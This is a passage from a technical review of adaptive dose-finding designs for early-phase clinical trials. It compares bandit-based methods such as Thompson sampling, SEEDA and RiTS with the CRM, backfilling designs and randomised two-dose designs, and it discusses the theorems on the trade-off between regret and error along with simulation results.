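The second step is less cautious than it sounds. A higher *a* means lower toxicity, so the margin makes a dose more likely to be included. The set contains the doses that investigators have not yet shown to be too toxic, which early in a trial may be all of them.

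The third step favours doses with few patients. Suppose that after 40 patients in total, 12 of 20 responded on dose 3 and 3 of 6 on dose 4. With *c* = 2, the value is 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21 for dose 3 and 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61 for dose 4, so the next patient gets dose 4. In a trial of this size, the added term is larger than any realistic difference between response rates, so the rule mostly spreads patients over the admissible doses.

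Shen and colleagues prove four results about the design:

- The number of responses lost, compared with giving everyone the best dose, grows only like ln *n*, apart from a term proportional to *nδ*.
- With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the average toxicity exceeds *θ* by no more than a small amount.
- The expected number of patients on doses above the limit stays below a constant, however long the trial runs.
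- The probability of recommending the wrong dose falls exponentially with *n*. The right dose here means the highest dose within the toxicity limit.

The third result looks better than anything proved for Thompson sampling, where the number of patients on each overly toxic dose keeps growing with ln *n*. The difference comes from the shared curve, which lets every patient on a safe dose also provide evidence about the toxic ones, so investigators can rule those out without giving them to more patients. But the guarantee holds only if the curve is right. Oron and Hoff's 15-dose trial shows what can happen when a one-parameter curve is wrong.

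If efficacy levels off, several doses have the same response rate, and SEEDA does not favour the lowest. A second version, SEEDA-Plateau, compares the dose that has the best observed response rate with its two neighbours. At the end of the trial, it recommends either the dose where the gains in efficacy seem to stop or the highest dose that looks safe, whichever is lower.

Shen and colleagues tested both on the plateau drug described earlier, for which dose 3 is optimal and doses 5 and 6 exceed the toxicity limit of 0.35. SEEDA recommended doses 3 and 4 each in 47% of the simulated trials, while SEEDA-Plateau recommended dose 3 in 87%. But each simulated trial had 900 patients, far more than any phase I trial would enrol. SEEDA-Plateau still gave doses 5 and 6 to 16% of patients, or more than 140 per trial.

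The start of the trial raises a harder objection. Shen and colleagues' design assigns patients in groups of three, and each of the first six groups gets a different dose. Dose 6 has a toxicity probability of 0.60, so the group that gets it has a 94% chance of at least one serious reaction. Investigators could instead start by escalating the dose cautiously, but the proofs do not cover that design.

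### What gradual escalation costs

*Adaptive Seamless Dose-Finding Trials* (Chen and Khademi, 2024) calculates how much is lost by raising the dose gradually. It considers efficacy and toxicity together and assumes no particular shape for either dose-response curve. Its first algorithm raises the dose step by step, as in an ordinary phase I trial. Its second uses a bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range where the safety limit could lie, and then chooses doses optimistically within the range it has found to be safe.

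In a trial with *N* patients, the first algorithm's regret grows like *N*^(3/4) and the second's like *N*^(2/3). Both rates are provably the best possible for their type of design, so any design that escalates gradually has higher regret in the long run.

The difference is modest at realistic trial sizes. Ignoring constants, the two rates differ by a factor of *N*^(1/12), which is 1.35 for 36 patients and about 2.2 for 10,000. A bisection search would also give early patients a middle dose before anyone had taken the doses below it, and the M.D. Anderson trial that allowed skipping doses shows how badly such a jump can go. Chen and Khademi themselves recommend the escalating algorithm when investigators know little about the drug's toxicity, as is usual in a first trial.

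### Weighing safety instead of capping it

Investigators know more by phase IIb, when they compare several doses and a placebo in a few hundred people. For this stage, *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of Thompson sampling that accounts for each participant's characteristics, such as age or disease severity, which makes it a contextual bandit.

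The method, RiTS, uses separate models for efficacy and safety. For each new participant, a computer draws an efficacy score and a safety score for every dose and combines them as

*w* × efficacy + (1 − *w*) × safety.

The draw selects the dose with the highest weighted total. Suppose the values drawn for dose 3 are 2.6 for efficacy and 1.9 for safety, and those for dose 4 are 2.9 and 1.4. If the weight on efficacy, *w*, is 0.5, dose 3 has the higher total (2.25 against 2.15), but if *w* is 0.8, dose 4 does (2.60 against 2.46). Kanrar and colleagues suggest that cancer trials might accept more risk in return for benefit than skin disease trials would.

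The investigators first assign some participants, 24 in the simulations, to the doses and placebo with equal probability. After that, every dose and the placebo keep a minimum chance of selection, typically 5% or 10%, because investigators cannot reliably estimate the effect of a dose that very few participants receive.

In one simulation with a minimum allocation probability of 0.5%, the confidence limits for the middle dose missed its true effect at some point in 65% of trials under Thompson sampling on efficacy alone and in 17% under RiTS. The intended rate was below 2%. Raising the minimum to 10% reduced these rates to 2% and 3%, respectively.

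Kanrar and colleagues also simulated a re-run of a completed phase IIb trial in alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss. The trial had 654 participants, five doses and a placebo. They resampled the participants and used a statistical model to estimate how each would have done on other doses. The highest dose had the best average efficacy but the worst safety. When efficacy and safety were weighted equally, the third of the five doses had the best combined score, 0.10 against 0.07 for the highest. RiTS gave the highest dose to fewer people than a sampler that ignored safety, and it favoured the third dose, which was later approved.

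Equal randomisation still identified the most effective dose more reliably and met the rule for stopping early more often. Kanrar and colleagues accept that protecting participants this way makes trials longer. Their method gives toxicity a weight but sets no limit on it. Every dose, including dangerous ones, keeps a minimum chance of being assigned, so the method makes sense only after an earlier trial has removed the dangerous ones.

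### Exploring below the current dose

Backfilling allows exploration without the risk of overdosing. Investigators enrol extra patients at lower doses that have already passed the safety check, while escalation continues at higher doses. *BE-BOIN*, a paper on a design with backfilling, notes that the FDA's guidance mentions such cohorts as a way to learn more about several doses before a trial that compares them.

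The extra patients may still get too weak a dose, but they provide information that an escalation rarely collects. If three patients take dose 3 of the plateau drug, the standard error of the observed response rate is 0.28. Adding six more patients reduces it to 0.16.

The extra data can also change the MTD itself. *Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies* (2022) describes a simulated trial of a radioactive drug in which investigators add two groups of three patients to each dose once the escalation has moved past it. The escalation reaches 4.5 megabecquerels either way, but the investigators recommend that dose without backfilling and 3.5 with it. One simulated run can't show which recommendation was right, but it shows that a dozen or more results at lower doses can outweigh those at the top.

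Investigators must also decide how to divide the extra patients among the open doses. In 2021, Dehbi and colleagues proposed randomising them based on hypothesis tests. In 2024, Pin and colleagues proposed response-adaptive randomisation, which sends more patients to the doses that are doing better. Their method applies Thompson's idea only to doses that have passed a safety check.

*BARD* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines backfilling with a second, randomised stage. In the first stage, investigators escalate the dose and backfill below it. In the second, they randomise patients among the most promising doses to find the optimal one. This randomisation adapts to keep patients' characteristics similar across the dose groups, rather than to favour the dose that is doing better, as Thompson's does. This lets investigators combine data from both stages, so they need fewer patients than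 if they started the second stage without the earlier data.

Investigators using the free software for the design, *Dose Optimization with Backfill and Adaptive Randomization (BARD)*, cap the number of patients per dose and close a dose to backfilling when it reaches the cap. They also drop a dose if the probability that its toxicity exceeds the target rises above a chosen cut-off. The cap limits how many people receive a low dose that turns out to be too weak.

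In practice, trial protocols often define backfilling poorly, according to *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* (2026), which extends the method to pairs of drugs. If a protocol doesn't say which doses are open and who gets them, individual doctors decide. They may give their frailer patients the lower doses, which could make those doses look less effective than they are.

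## Can one design serve both aims? What has been proved

The four views disagree about how often a participant should get a dose other than the one that looks best. Several theorems limit what any answer can achieve. Theorems on the ordinary bandit problem, where the best arm is the one with the highest success rate, link a design's regret to its error probability. Theorems on the search for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) describe what happens in a very long trial if investigators always give the dose that looks best.

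### Why low regret means a larger error

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that the lower a design keeps its regret, the larger its error must be in a long trial. Regret is the expected number of successes lost because some patients got an inferior treatment.

The theorem applies to a design whose regret after *n* patients is at most a constant multiple of some function *ε*(*n*), whatever the true success rates are. It also assumes at least three treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, all with different success rates and none with a rate of 100%. Then, for at least one way of matching the rates to the treatments, the recommended treatment falls short of the best one, on average, by at least

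(*Δ*/2) × *e*^(−*D*·*ε*(*n*)).

Here *Δ* is the gap between the two highest success rates, and *D* is a constant that depends on the rates. A wrong recommendation loses at most one success per patient, so the error probability is also at least this large. The condition about matching rates to treatments is needed because a design that always recommends treatment 1 never makes a mistake if treatment 1 happens to be the best.

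For the designs with the lowest possible regret, *ε*(*n*) is ln *n*, and the formula becomes a power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². If a design gives every treatment a fixed share of the patients, *ε*(*n*) is *n*, and the lower limit on the error shrinks exponentially. Bubeck and colleagues show that equal allocation reaches an exponential rate, and the bound given earlier shows the same for Sequential Halving. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which the expected shortfall is at least *e*^(−*C* × regret) for some constant *C*. Doubling the regret therefore squares the lower limit, for example from 10% to 1%.

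The proof relies on an unlucky trial. Suppose the success rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the best and worst treatments both happen to fail in every patient who receives them. The investigators then cannot tell which of the two is better. Recommending the middle treatment is wrong, and recommending either of the others is wrong under one of the two ways of labelling them. Averaged over both labellings, the investigators are wrong at least half the time.

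The chance of such a trial depends on how many patients get the two failing treatments. A low-regret design can't give them to many patients, because a treatment that has only failed may be useless, and each extra patient would then add to the regret. If each treatment gets *t* patients, the chance that both fail every patient is 0.4*^t* × 0.8*^t*, or 0.32*^t*. The table compares a design that gives each failing treatment ln *n* patients with one that gives each 10% of the patients.

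| Patients in the trial | ln *n* | Chance that all fail | 10% of patients | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.6 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 1.7% |
| 360 | 5.9 | 0.12% | 36 | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 3,600 | 8.2 | 0.009% | 360 | practically zero |

The two designs do not differ at 36 patients. This is also only one possible error, and in a small trial investigators are much more likely to confuse 0.6 with 0.5.

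Bubeck and colleagues warn that their theorem describes large trials. In trials of moderate size, a low-regret design can have the smaller error, because an equal split keeps assigning patients to clearly bad treatments. The conflict also almost disappears if we fix the trial size *n* and consider the success rates that are hardest for that size. The average shortfall is then roughly proportional to 1/√*n* under either kind of design, apart from logarithmic factors, because in the hardest case the success rates are too close to tell apart with *n* patients.

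Low regret also guarantees a reasonable recommendation in the long run. If investigators recommend a treatment at random, with probability proportional to the number of patients who received it, the expected shortfall is exactly the regret divided by *n*. Aziz and colleagues use this to show that the error probability of Thompson sampling, whose regret grows like ln *n*, is at most a constant times ln(*n*)/*n*. The error probability therefore goes to zero as *n* grows, but they note that the trial must be very large before the bound falls below 1.

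Bubeck and colleagues give medical trials as the typical case where regret matters, because the participants are ill and a wrong treatment does them serious harm. Their contrasting example is a cosmetics company testing cream formulas, where only the product it finally sells matters. A phase I cancer trial belongs in both categories.

### How much regret a smaller error costs

The constant *D* depends on the unknown success rates, so the theorem doesn't tell investigators how much regret they must accept for a given error. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, worked out an explicit price for trials with a fixed number of patients. Suppose there are *L* treatments and the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a design's error probability is at most *e*^(−*φ*)/4 for every set of success rates in which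 the best treatment leads by at least *Δ*. Then its worst-case regret over those sets is at least

*φ* × (*L* − 1) / (8*Δ*).

The rough reason is that ruling out a treatment that is worse by *Δ*, with an error probability of about *e*^(−*φ*), takes a number of patients proportional to *φ*/*Δ*². Each of these patients loses *Δ* on average, so each of the *L* − 1 inferior treatments adds about *φ*/*Δ* to the total loss.

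With six treatments and a lead of at least 0.15, the formula gives these minimum prices:

| Error probability at most | Successes lost, at least | Patients on inferior treatments, if each loses 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 25 |
| 1% | 13.4 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 23.0 | 153 |

Each tenfold cut in the error raises the minimum number of successes lost by about 9.6, however many patients the trial has. These figures are lower limits, and a real design may lose many more. A second theorem assumes a limit on the variance of the outcomes instead of on their range. For yes-or-no outcomes, whose variance is at most 1/4, it gives the same figures.

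Zhong and colleagues also built a design, BoBW-lil'UCB(*γ*), that investigators can tune towards either aim ("BoBW" stands for "best of both worlds"). Each patient gets the treatment with the highest sum of observed success rate and a bonus, which shrinks as more patients take that treatment. Raising *γ* makes the bonuses smaller, so the design exploits more.

If *γ* is (ln *n*)/*n*, the regret grows only like ln *n*, which is the slowest possible rate. If *γ* shrinks exponentially with *n*, the error probability falls exponentially. By their theorem, no design can achieve both. They tested the design on film ratings and on laboratory data about 109 compounds that might block a particular enzyme. It found the best option with an error below 1% and had less regret than a rival tunable algorithm.

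The guarantees apply to experiments far larger than a phase I trial. With the settings from their experiments, *γ* = (ln 36)/36 and 36 patients, the bonuses are larger than any possible difference between success rates. Even if one of six treatments always worked and the other five never did, only about 12 of the 36 patients would get the one that works.

### Trial length against total regret

Both results fix the size of the trial and count only its participants. Anscombe and Colton counted everyone the decision would affect, and Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, do the same for bandit designs. In their model, *n* is the whole population, and the investigators experiment for as long as they choose, then give everyone else a single treatment. Qin and Russo measure the length of the experiment and the total regret during and after it.

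Someone who cares only about total regret has a reason never to stop, since committing to one treatment gives up the chance to correct a mistake. Qin and Russo prove that a design can approach the lowest possible regret only if its experiment becomes longer and longer relative to ln *n*. But accepting slightly more regret makes the experiment much shorter. For any *β* of at least 1/3 and below 1, some design has

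- an experiment at most 1/(1 − *β*) times as long as the shortest possible one, and
- a total regret at most 1/*β* times the lowest possible.

At *β* = 1/2, the regret and the length of the experiment are each at most double their minimum. At *β* = 0.9, the regret is at most 11% above its minimum, and the experiment is at most ten times its minimum length.

Top-two Thompson sampling is a family of rules that reaches every point on this frontier. For each patient, the investigators run Thompson sampling until it has drawn two different treatments. They give the patient the first, called the leader, with probability *β*, and otherwise the second, called the challenger. If one treatment already has a 98% chance of being the best, ordinary Thompson sampling gives the others to only 2% of patients, so evidence about them builds up very slowly. The top-two rule with *β* = 1/2 gives them to about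 half.

The choice of *β* depends on how much the investigators dislike a long experiment, but the best division of the remaining patients among the inferior treatments does not. That division makes the evidence against every inferior treatment grow at the same rate, so close rivals get many patients and obviously poor treatments get few. Top-two sampling does this automatically, because a treatment that looks poor is rarely chosen as the challenger.

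This trade-off is much milder than the one Bubeck and colleagues found, but the two results are consistent. An exponentially small error probability is worth having only if exponentially many people benefit. In a population of *n*, an error probability of 1/*n* means losing at most about one success on average, and an experiment can reach that probability with a number of patients proportional to ln *n*.

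Qin and Russo say their theory does not suit small populations, costly experiments or treatments that are hard to tell apart. The theory assumes fixed differences between the treatments and a population that grows without limit. They prove the result for the top-two rule, with normally distributed outcomes and no two treatments having the same mean outcome.

With six treatments and a population of 10,000, their stopping rule would require the leading treatment to be about 9.5 standard errors ahead of every rival after 36 patients, whereas investigators usually accept about 2. If two treatments' success rates differed by 30 percentage points, a lead of 9.5 standard errors would take more than 500 patients on each.

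### Whether the conflict carries over to the MTD

All these theorems concern the arm with the highest mean. Aziz and colleagues say that such a trade-off "may also exist" for the MTD, but they do not prove it. They thought a precise statement would apply only to large trials and would be of little interest for real trials.

The proof depends on relabelling the treatments, so it does not transfer directly to doses, which come in order. Swapping the toxicity probabilities of doses 1 and 6 would break that order. The order also lets investigators learn about a dose without giving it.

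But the order doesn't help investigators decide between the two doses on either side of the target. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) explains that in a long trial the search for the MTD comes down to which of two neighbouring doses is closer to the target. The answer depends on whether the average of their toxicity probabilities is above or below the target. If a low-regret design gives almost everyone the MTD and only about ln *n* patients its neighbour, the estimate for the neighbour comes from those few patients, and the chance that it is badly wrong falls only like a power of *n*. The trade-off therefore probably remains between neighbouring doses, although this argument is heuristic and not a proof.

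A dose-toxicity curve with one unknown parameter would change this. If the true curve has the assumed shape, results at the MTD also show how toxic the neighbouring doses are, so there is nothing to gain by giving those doses to anyone. Supporters of greedy designs therefore rely heavily on the curve.

### How a greedy design can settle on the wrong dose

Supporters of greedy designs argue that giving each patient the estimated MTD also leads to a good recommendation. One test of this claim is consistency, meaning that the recommended dose settles on the true MTD as the trial grows without limit. The 3+3 rule can't meet this standard because it always stops after a few groups of patients. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) adds that the toxicity rate the rule targets in practice is probably between 0.16 and 0.25, not the one in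 three that many people assume.

Azriel and colleagues asked whether greedy designs are consistent. They assume only that there is a limited set of doses and that the probability of toxicity rises with the dose and lies strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that no design, even one that uses all earlier results to choose each dose, can guarantee for every such dose-toxicity curve that all patients from some point on get the MTD.

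To see why, take a target of 0.30 and two possible drugs with five doses:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Dose 2 |
| Drug B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Dose 3 |

The drugs differ only at dose 3. If a design always ends up giving only the MTD, then with drug A it must give every patient dose 2 from some point on. It commits to dose 2 after a limited number of results, for example after three patients have taken dose 3 and all three have had serious reactions. With drug A, the probability that all three have serious reactions is 0.45³, or about 9%.

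With drug B the same three reactions are less likely, but they still happen 3% of the time. From then on the investigators see only results from dose 2, which is equally toxic for both drugs. They can't tell from these results which drug they have, so the design can stay on dose 2 forever, even though drug B's MTD is dose 3.

A greedy design always gives the estimated MTD, so if its estimate settles on the true MTD, eventually every patient gets the MTD. The theorem shows that no design can do this for every curve, so no greedy design can be consistent for every curve.

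The theorem does not cover how often a greedy design goes wrong, which depends on the design and the drug. The mistake in the example would also be moderate, since dose 2 is 0.10 from the target and dose 3 is 0.02 from it.

The same argument applies to a model with two or more unknown parameters, because results at one dose don't determine the rest of the curve. O'Quigley and his co-authors use this point to defend the one-parameter CRM, while Azriel and colleagues use it against greedy designs in general. Fedorov and colleagues, who call designs that always aim for the dose that currently looks best "best intention" designs, also found that they can get stuck on the wrong dose.

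Interval designs have a related problem, even though they are not strictly greedy. If the target toxicity is 0.30 and two neighbouring doses have toxicities of 0.25 and 0.31, both are inside BOIN's interval for keeping the current dose, so a long trial may stay on whichever it reaches first.

The result depends on the limited set of doses. Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that the conflict can disappear in a long experiment if the dose can take any value and the response is a straight-line function of it. Investigators can then treat each person at the current estimate of the best dose, as long as they keep that estimate within bounds.

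### When the CRM finds the MTD anyway

The one-parameter CRM can escape the trap because a result at one dose changes its estimates for all the others. If it keeps giving the same dose, its estimate of that dose's toxicity eventually converges to the true value, which only one value of its parameter *a* fits. That value determines the whole fitted curve. The design moves to another dose if the curve puts that dose's toxicity closer to the target, and otherwise it stays.

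To find out whether the CRM is consistent for a given drug, we can therefore take each dose in turn, fit the curve to its true toxicity, and see which dose the curve then favours. Shen and O'Quigley (1996) proved consistency under a strict condition, which requires every one of these curves to favour the MTD. Cheung and Chappell (2002) proposed a weaker condition:

- Curves fitted at doses below the MTD favour a higher dose than the one they were fitted to.
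- Curves fitted at doses above the MTD favour a lower one.
- The curve fitted at the MTD favours the MTD.

Azriel and colleagues, writing in 2010, described this weaker condition only as conjectured to be enough.

The next table shows whether both conditions hold for one of the simulated drugs, with prior guesses that rise from 0.05 to 0.70. Dose 3 is the MTD whether the target is 0.20 or 0.30.

| Dose | Prior guess | True toxicity | Value of *a* that fits | Favoured dose, target 0.20 | Favoured dose, target 0.30 |
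|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |

With a target of 0.20, the strict condition fails, because the curves fitted at doses 4, 5 and 6 point to doses that are too low. The weaker condition holds. Results from patients on dose 4 would move the design down to dose 2, and results there would then move it up to dose 3, where it would stay.

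With a target of 0.30, even the weaker condition fails. Results at dose 3 push the design up to dose 4, and results at dose 4 push it back down. It would keep moving between them, so its recommendation would depend on when the trial ended. This agrees with simulations by Azriel and colleagues of trials of up to 500 patients. Among the cases they tried, the CRM found the MTD reliably in large trials only for this drug with the target of 0.20.

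Both conditions depend on the true toxicities, which nobody knows. Investigators can choose prior guesses that satisfy the conditions for a wide range of plausible drugs, but they can't check whether their own drug is among them.

### Designs that keep testing two doses

Azriel and colleagues conclude that investigators should try to learn about the two doses closest to the target instead of concentrating on one. They build on Mukerjee's 1981 method of treating patients in pairs.

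The investigators estimate the toxicity of each dose from the observed rates. If a higher dose shows a lower rate than the dose below it, they pool the two. This method, called isotonic regression, assumes only that toxicity doesn't fall as the dose rises. The investigators then find the two neighbouring doses whose estimates lie on either side of the target, and give each dose to one patient of the next pair. If all the estimates are below the target, both patients get the highest dose, and if all are above it, both get the lowest.

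Suppose the target is 0.30 and the results so far are these:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Observed rate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after pooling | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The observed rates at doses 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the investigators pool them, which gives 2 of 9, or 0.22. The target lies between the estimated rates for doses 3 and 4, so one of the next two patients gets dose 3 and the other gets dose 4. If the trial ended now, the investigators would recommend dose 3, because the target is below 0.36, the midpoint between 0.22 and 0.50.

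If the target lies strictly between the toxicities of two neighbouring doses, this method eventually gives only those two doses, and the estimated MTD settles on the true MTD. Azriel and colleagues prove this for every increasing dose-toxicity curve. They also prove that the estimate is consistent if one dose is exactly on target or if the target lies outside the range of the doses' toxicities.

But half of the patients keep getting the wrong one of the two doses, however long the trial goes on, so the regret is about *n*/2 in the long run. For drug B in the earlier example, half would get dose 3, with a toxicity of 0.32, and half dose 2, with a toxicity of 0.20.

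The proof works for any design that keeps returning to both doses while the target seems to lie between them, even if it doesn't split patients equally. One example is a method published by Ivanova and colleagues in 2003. With a target of 0.29, the dose goes up if its estimated toxicity is below the target and neither of the last two patients had a serious reaction. It goes down if the estimate is above the target and at least one of them did. Otherwise it stays the same. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* compares ways of dividing patients between the two doses and finds that the choice makes a negligible difference at practical sample sizes. The split can therefore favour the participants without making the recommendation much worse.

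Azriel and colleagues use this freedom in their randomised allocation design. Let *k* be the number of times so far that the target has seemed to lie between the same two doses. The next patient gets the estimated MTD with probability 1 − 1/*k* and the other dose with probability 1/*k*. If the target lies strictly between two toxicities, the estimated MTD is consistent, and the chance that a patient gets the true MTD approaches 100% as the trial grows.

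This does not contradict their theorem about greedy designs. Each patient is less likely than the last to get the other dose, but some later patient always will, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. It grows slowly: if the choice stays between the same two doses throughout, about 4 patients out of 36 get the other dose, and about 7 or 8 out of 1,000. With a chance of 1/*k*² instead, fewer than two patients on average would ever get it, and the design could get stuck with a wrong estimate.

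Such sparse exploration makes mistakes slow to correct. Suppose dose 4 has a toxicity of 0.29 and dose 5 has 0.45, with a target of 0.30. The lower limit proved by Aziz and colleagues implies that a design that keeps its regret low for every set of toxicities must give dose 5 to at least about 23 × ln *n* patients in a long trial. The randomised design, once it has settled on a dose, gives dose 5 to only about ln *n*, so in some trials it must stay with a wrong dose for a very long time.

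Azriel and colleagues found that the design worked better in small trials with more exploration, and they replaced *k* in the formula with *a* × *k* + 2, where *a* is a small constant. With *a* = 8/30, the first patient gets the estimated MTD with a probability of 56%, and this reaches 90% only when *k* is 30. The long-run guarantees do not change. If the design chooses between the same two doses throughout a trial of 36 patients, about 6 patients get the other dose, compared with about 4 under the original formula and 18 under Mukerjee's equal split.

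## How the designs compare in simulated trials of 20 to 60 patients

The theorems mostly describe trials with far more patients than any phase I trial, so statisticians use simulations to find out what happens with 20 to 60 patients. They choose a true toxicity probability for each dose, and a computer draws each patient's outcome from the probability for the dose that patient receives. The design assigns doses using only these outcomes, not the true probabilities. After thousands of simulated trials, the statisticians count how often the design recommended the true maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and how many patients received it. They can't do this for a real trial, because nobody knows the true MTD.

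### Nine imaginary drugs and 36 patients

Aziz and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials of each design on each of nine imaginary drugs. Every trial had six doses, a target toxicity of 0.30 and 36 patients treated in groups of three. The second drug is the earlier six-dose example, in which dose 4 is the MTD.

| Design | Trials recommending dose 4 | Patients on dose 4 | Patients on doses 5 and 6 | Expected serious reactions per trial |
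|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 53.9% | 29.9% | 28.6% | 9.9 |
| TS(0.05) | 51.5% | 30.2% | 26.0% | 9.6 |
| Plain Thompson sampling on a curve | 47.2% | 20.3% | 33.2% | 9.8 |
| TS_A | 44.3% | 23.9% | 15.7% | 7.7 |
| Thompson sampling, unrelated doses | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.2% | 9.0 |
| 3+3 | 28.6% | – | – | – |

The CRM is greedy. TS(0.05) draws a dose at random, but only from those whose estimated toxicity is within 0.05 of the CRM's choice, and TS_A draws only from doses that pass a safety check. The last column shows each dose's toxicity multiplied by the number of patients who took it. The 3+3 rule often stops before 36 patients, so Aziz and colleagues did not report its allocations. Its smaller trials also partly explain its low success rate.

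With 2,000 simulated trials per design, a gap of less than about three percentage points between two success rates could plausibly be due to chance. The CRM and TS(0.05) differ by less than that on this drug, so neither is clearly better at finding the MTD. TS_A found the MTD clearly less often, but it put about five fewer people per trial on doses above the MTD and had about two fewer serious reactions. It did this by underdosing more people, giving 61% of patients doses 1 to 3, compared with 42% under the CRM.

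The order of the designs changes from drug to drug. This table gives the share of trials that recommended the MTD for four of the others:

| Toxicity probabilities | MTD | CRM | TS(0.05) | TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.30 | Dose 6 | 74.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | Dose 5 | 54.1% | 55.9% | 46.7% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 | Dose 3 | 42.2% | 44.1% | 42.3% |
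| 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | Dose 2 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% |

By Aziz and colleagues' count, TS(0.05) and TS_A each beat the CRM on five of nine drugs. Most of these wins are too small to distinguish from chance. The clear win is on the first drug in this table, whose MTD is the highest dose. The CRM recommended dose 1 in 9.6% of those trials, although its toxicity is only 1%, compared with less than 3% for each of the three curve-based versions of Thompson sampling. Critics of greedy designs predict this kind of mistake, in which an unlucky early result keeps the trial at a low dose. Thompson sampling's random draws seem to have corrected some of these errors.

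The CRM in these simulations used the two-parameter curve, which O'Quigley and his co-authors advise against for greedy designs. The one-parameter version might have given different results.

### What the safety check gains and costs

Averaging the results for all nine drugs removes much of the noise:

| Average over nine drugs | CRM | TS(0.05) | Plain Thompson sampling on a curve | TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
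| Trials recommending the MTD | 56% | 57% | 55% | 54% |
| Patients on the MTD | 38% | 38% | 30% | 33% |
| Patients on a higher dose | 27% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Trials recommending a higher dose | 26% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

The designs differ far more in safety during the trial than in how well they find the best dose. The share of patients treated above the MTD ranges from 16% to 30%, while the designs are about equally good at finding the best dose.

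Plain Thompson sampling explored the most, but on average it put fewer patients on the MTD than the CRM did and recommended the MTD no more often. The proven conflict between low regret and low error applies to long trials, and with 36 patients extra exploration can increase both regret and error.

TS_A's safety advantage probably comes from its check, since plain Thompson sampling without the check gave more patients high doses than the CRM did. Aziz and colleagues did not give the CRM a similar check, so we can't tell from their results whether a greedy design with a check would be as safe as TS_A.

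Compared with the CRM, TS_A spared about four of the 36 participants a dose above the MTD, but it recommended such a dose in 30% of trials, against 26% for the CRM (last row of the table). This is probably because few of its participants took the higher doses, so the investigators knew less about them. If 10,000 later patients took whatever dose the trial recommended, and nobody corrected it, about 430 more of them on average would get a dose above the MTD with TS_A than with the CRM. Treating participants well and finding the best dose therefore do conflict at real trial sizes, in this case because protecting participants from toxic doses leaves investigators less certain which doses are toxic.

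### Drugs whose benefit levels off

Aziz and colleagues also simulated trials that record both toxicity and efficacy, using 13 imaginary drugs, 60 patients and a toxicity limit of 0.35. The comparison design was MTA-RA, which reduces exploration on a schedule. In these simulations, MTA-RA and TS_A apply the same safety and efficacy checks.

| Toxicity probabilities | Optimal dose | Trials recommending it: MTA-RA | Trials recommending it: TS_A | Patients above the limit: MTA-RA | Patients above the limit: TS_A |
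|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 | Dose 3 | 54.9% | 59.4% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | Dose 3 | 25.9% | 30.6% | 39.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | Dose 3 | 24.6% | 14.2% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | Dose 5 | 50.3% | 37.5% | 10.8% | 4.7% |

The first drug is the plateau example from earlier. For the second and third, efficacy keeps rising up to dose 4, which is just over the limit. For the second drug, MTA-RA recommended a dose over the limit in half of trials, while TS_A did so in 15%. For the third, the optimal dose is exactly at the limit, and TS_A usually recommended a lower dose.

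The last drug reaches its plateau only at dose 5. TS_A recommended dose 4, whose response rate is 0.35 compared with 0.55 at dose 5, in 32% of trials, and it stopped without recommending any dose in another 17%. MTA-RA also stopped too early in 15% of trials, but it recommended dose 5 in half of the trials.

Six of the 13 drugs have a plateau that begins at a dose with acceptable toxicity. TS_A recommended the optimal dose more often than MTA-RA for five of these, but four of the margins were 3.2 percentage points or less. For the sixth, MTA-RA recommended it more often by almost 13 points. Both designs averaged 52% over the six drugs. As in the toxicity-only trials, the designs were about equally good at finding the right dose but differed in how many patients they overdosed. TS_A gave fewer patients a dose over the limit for every drug.

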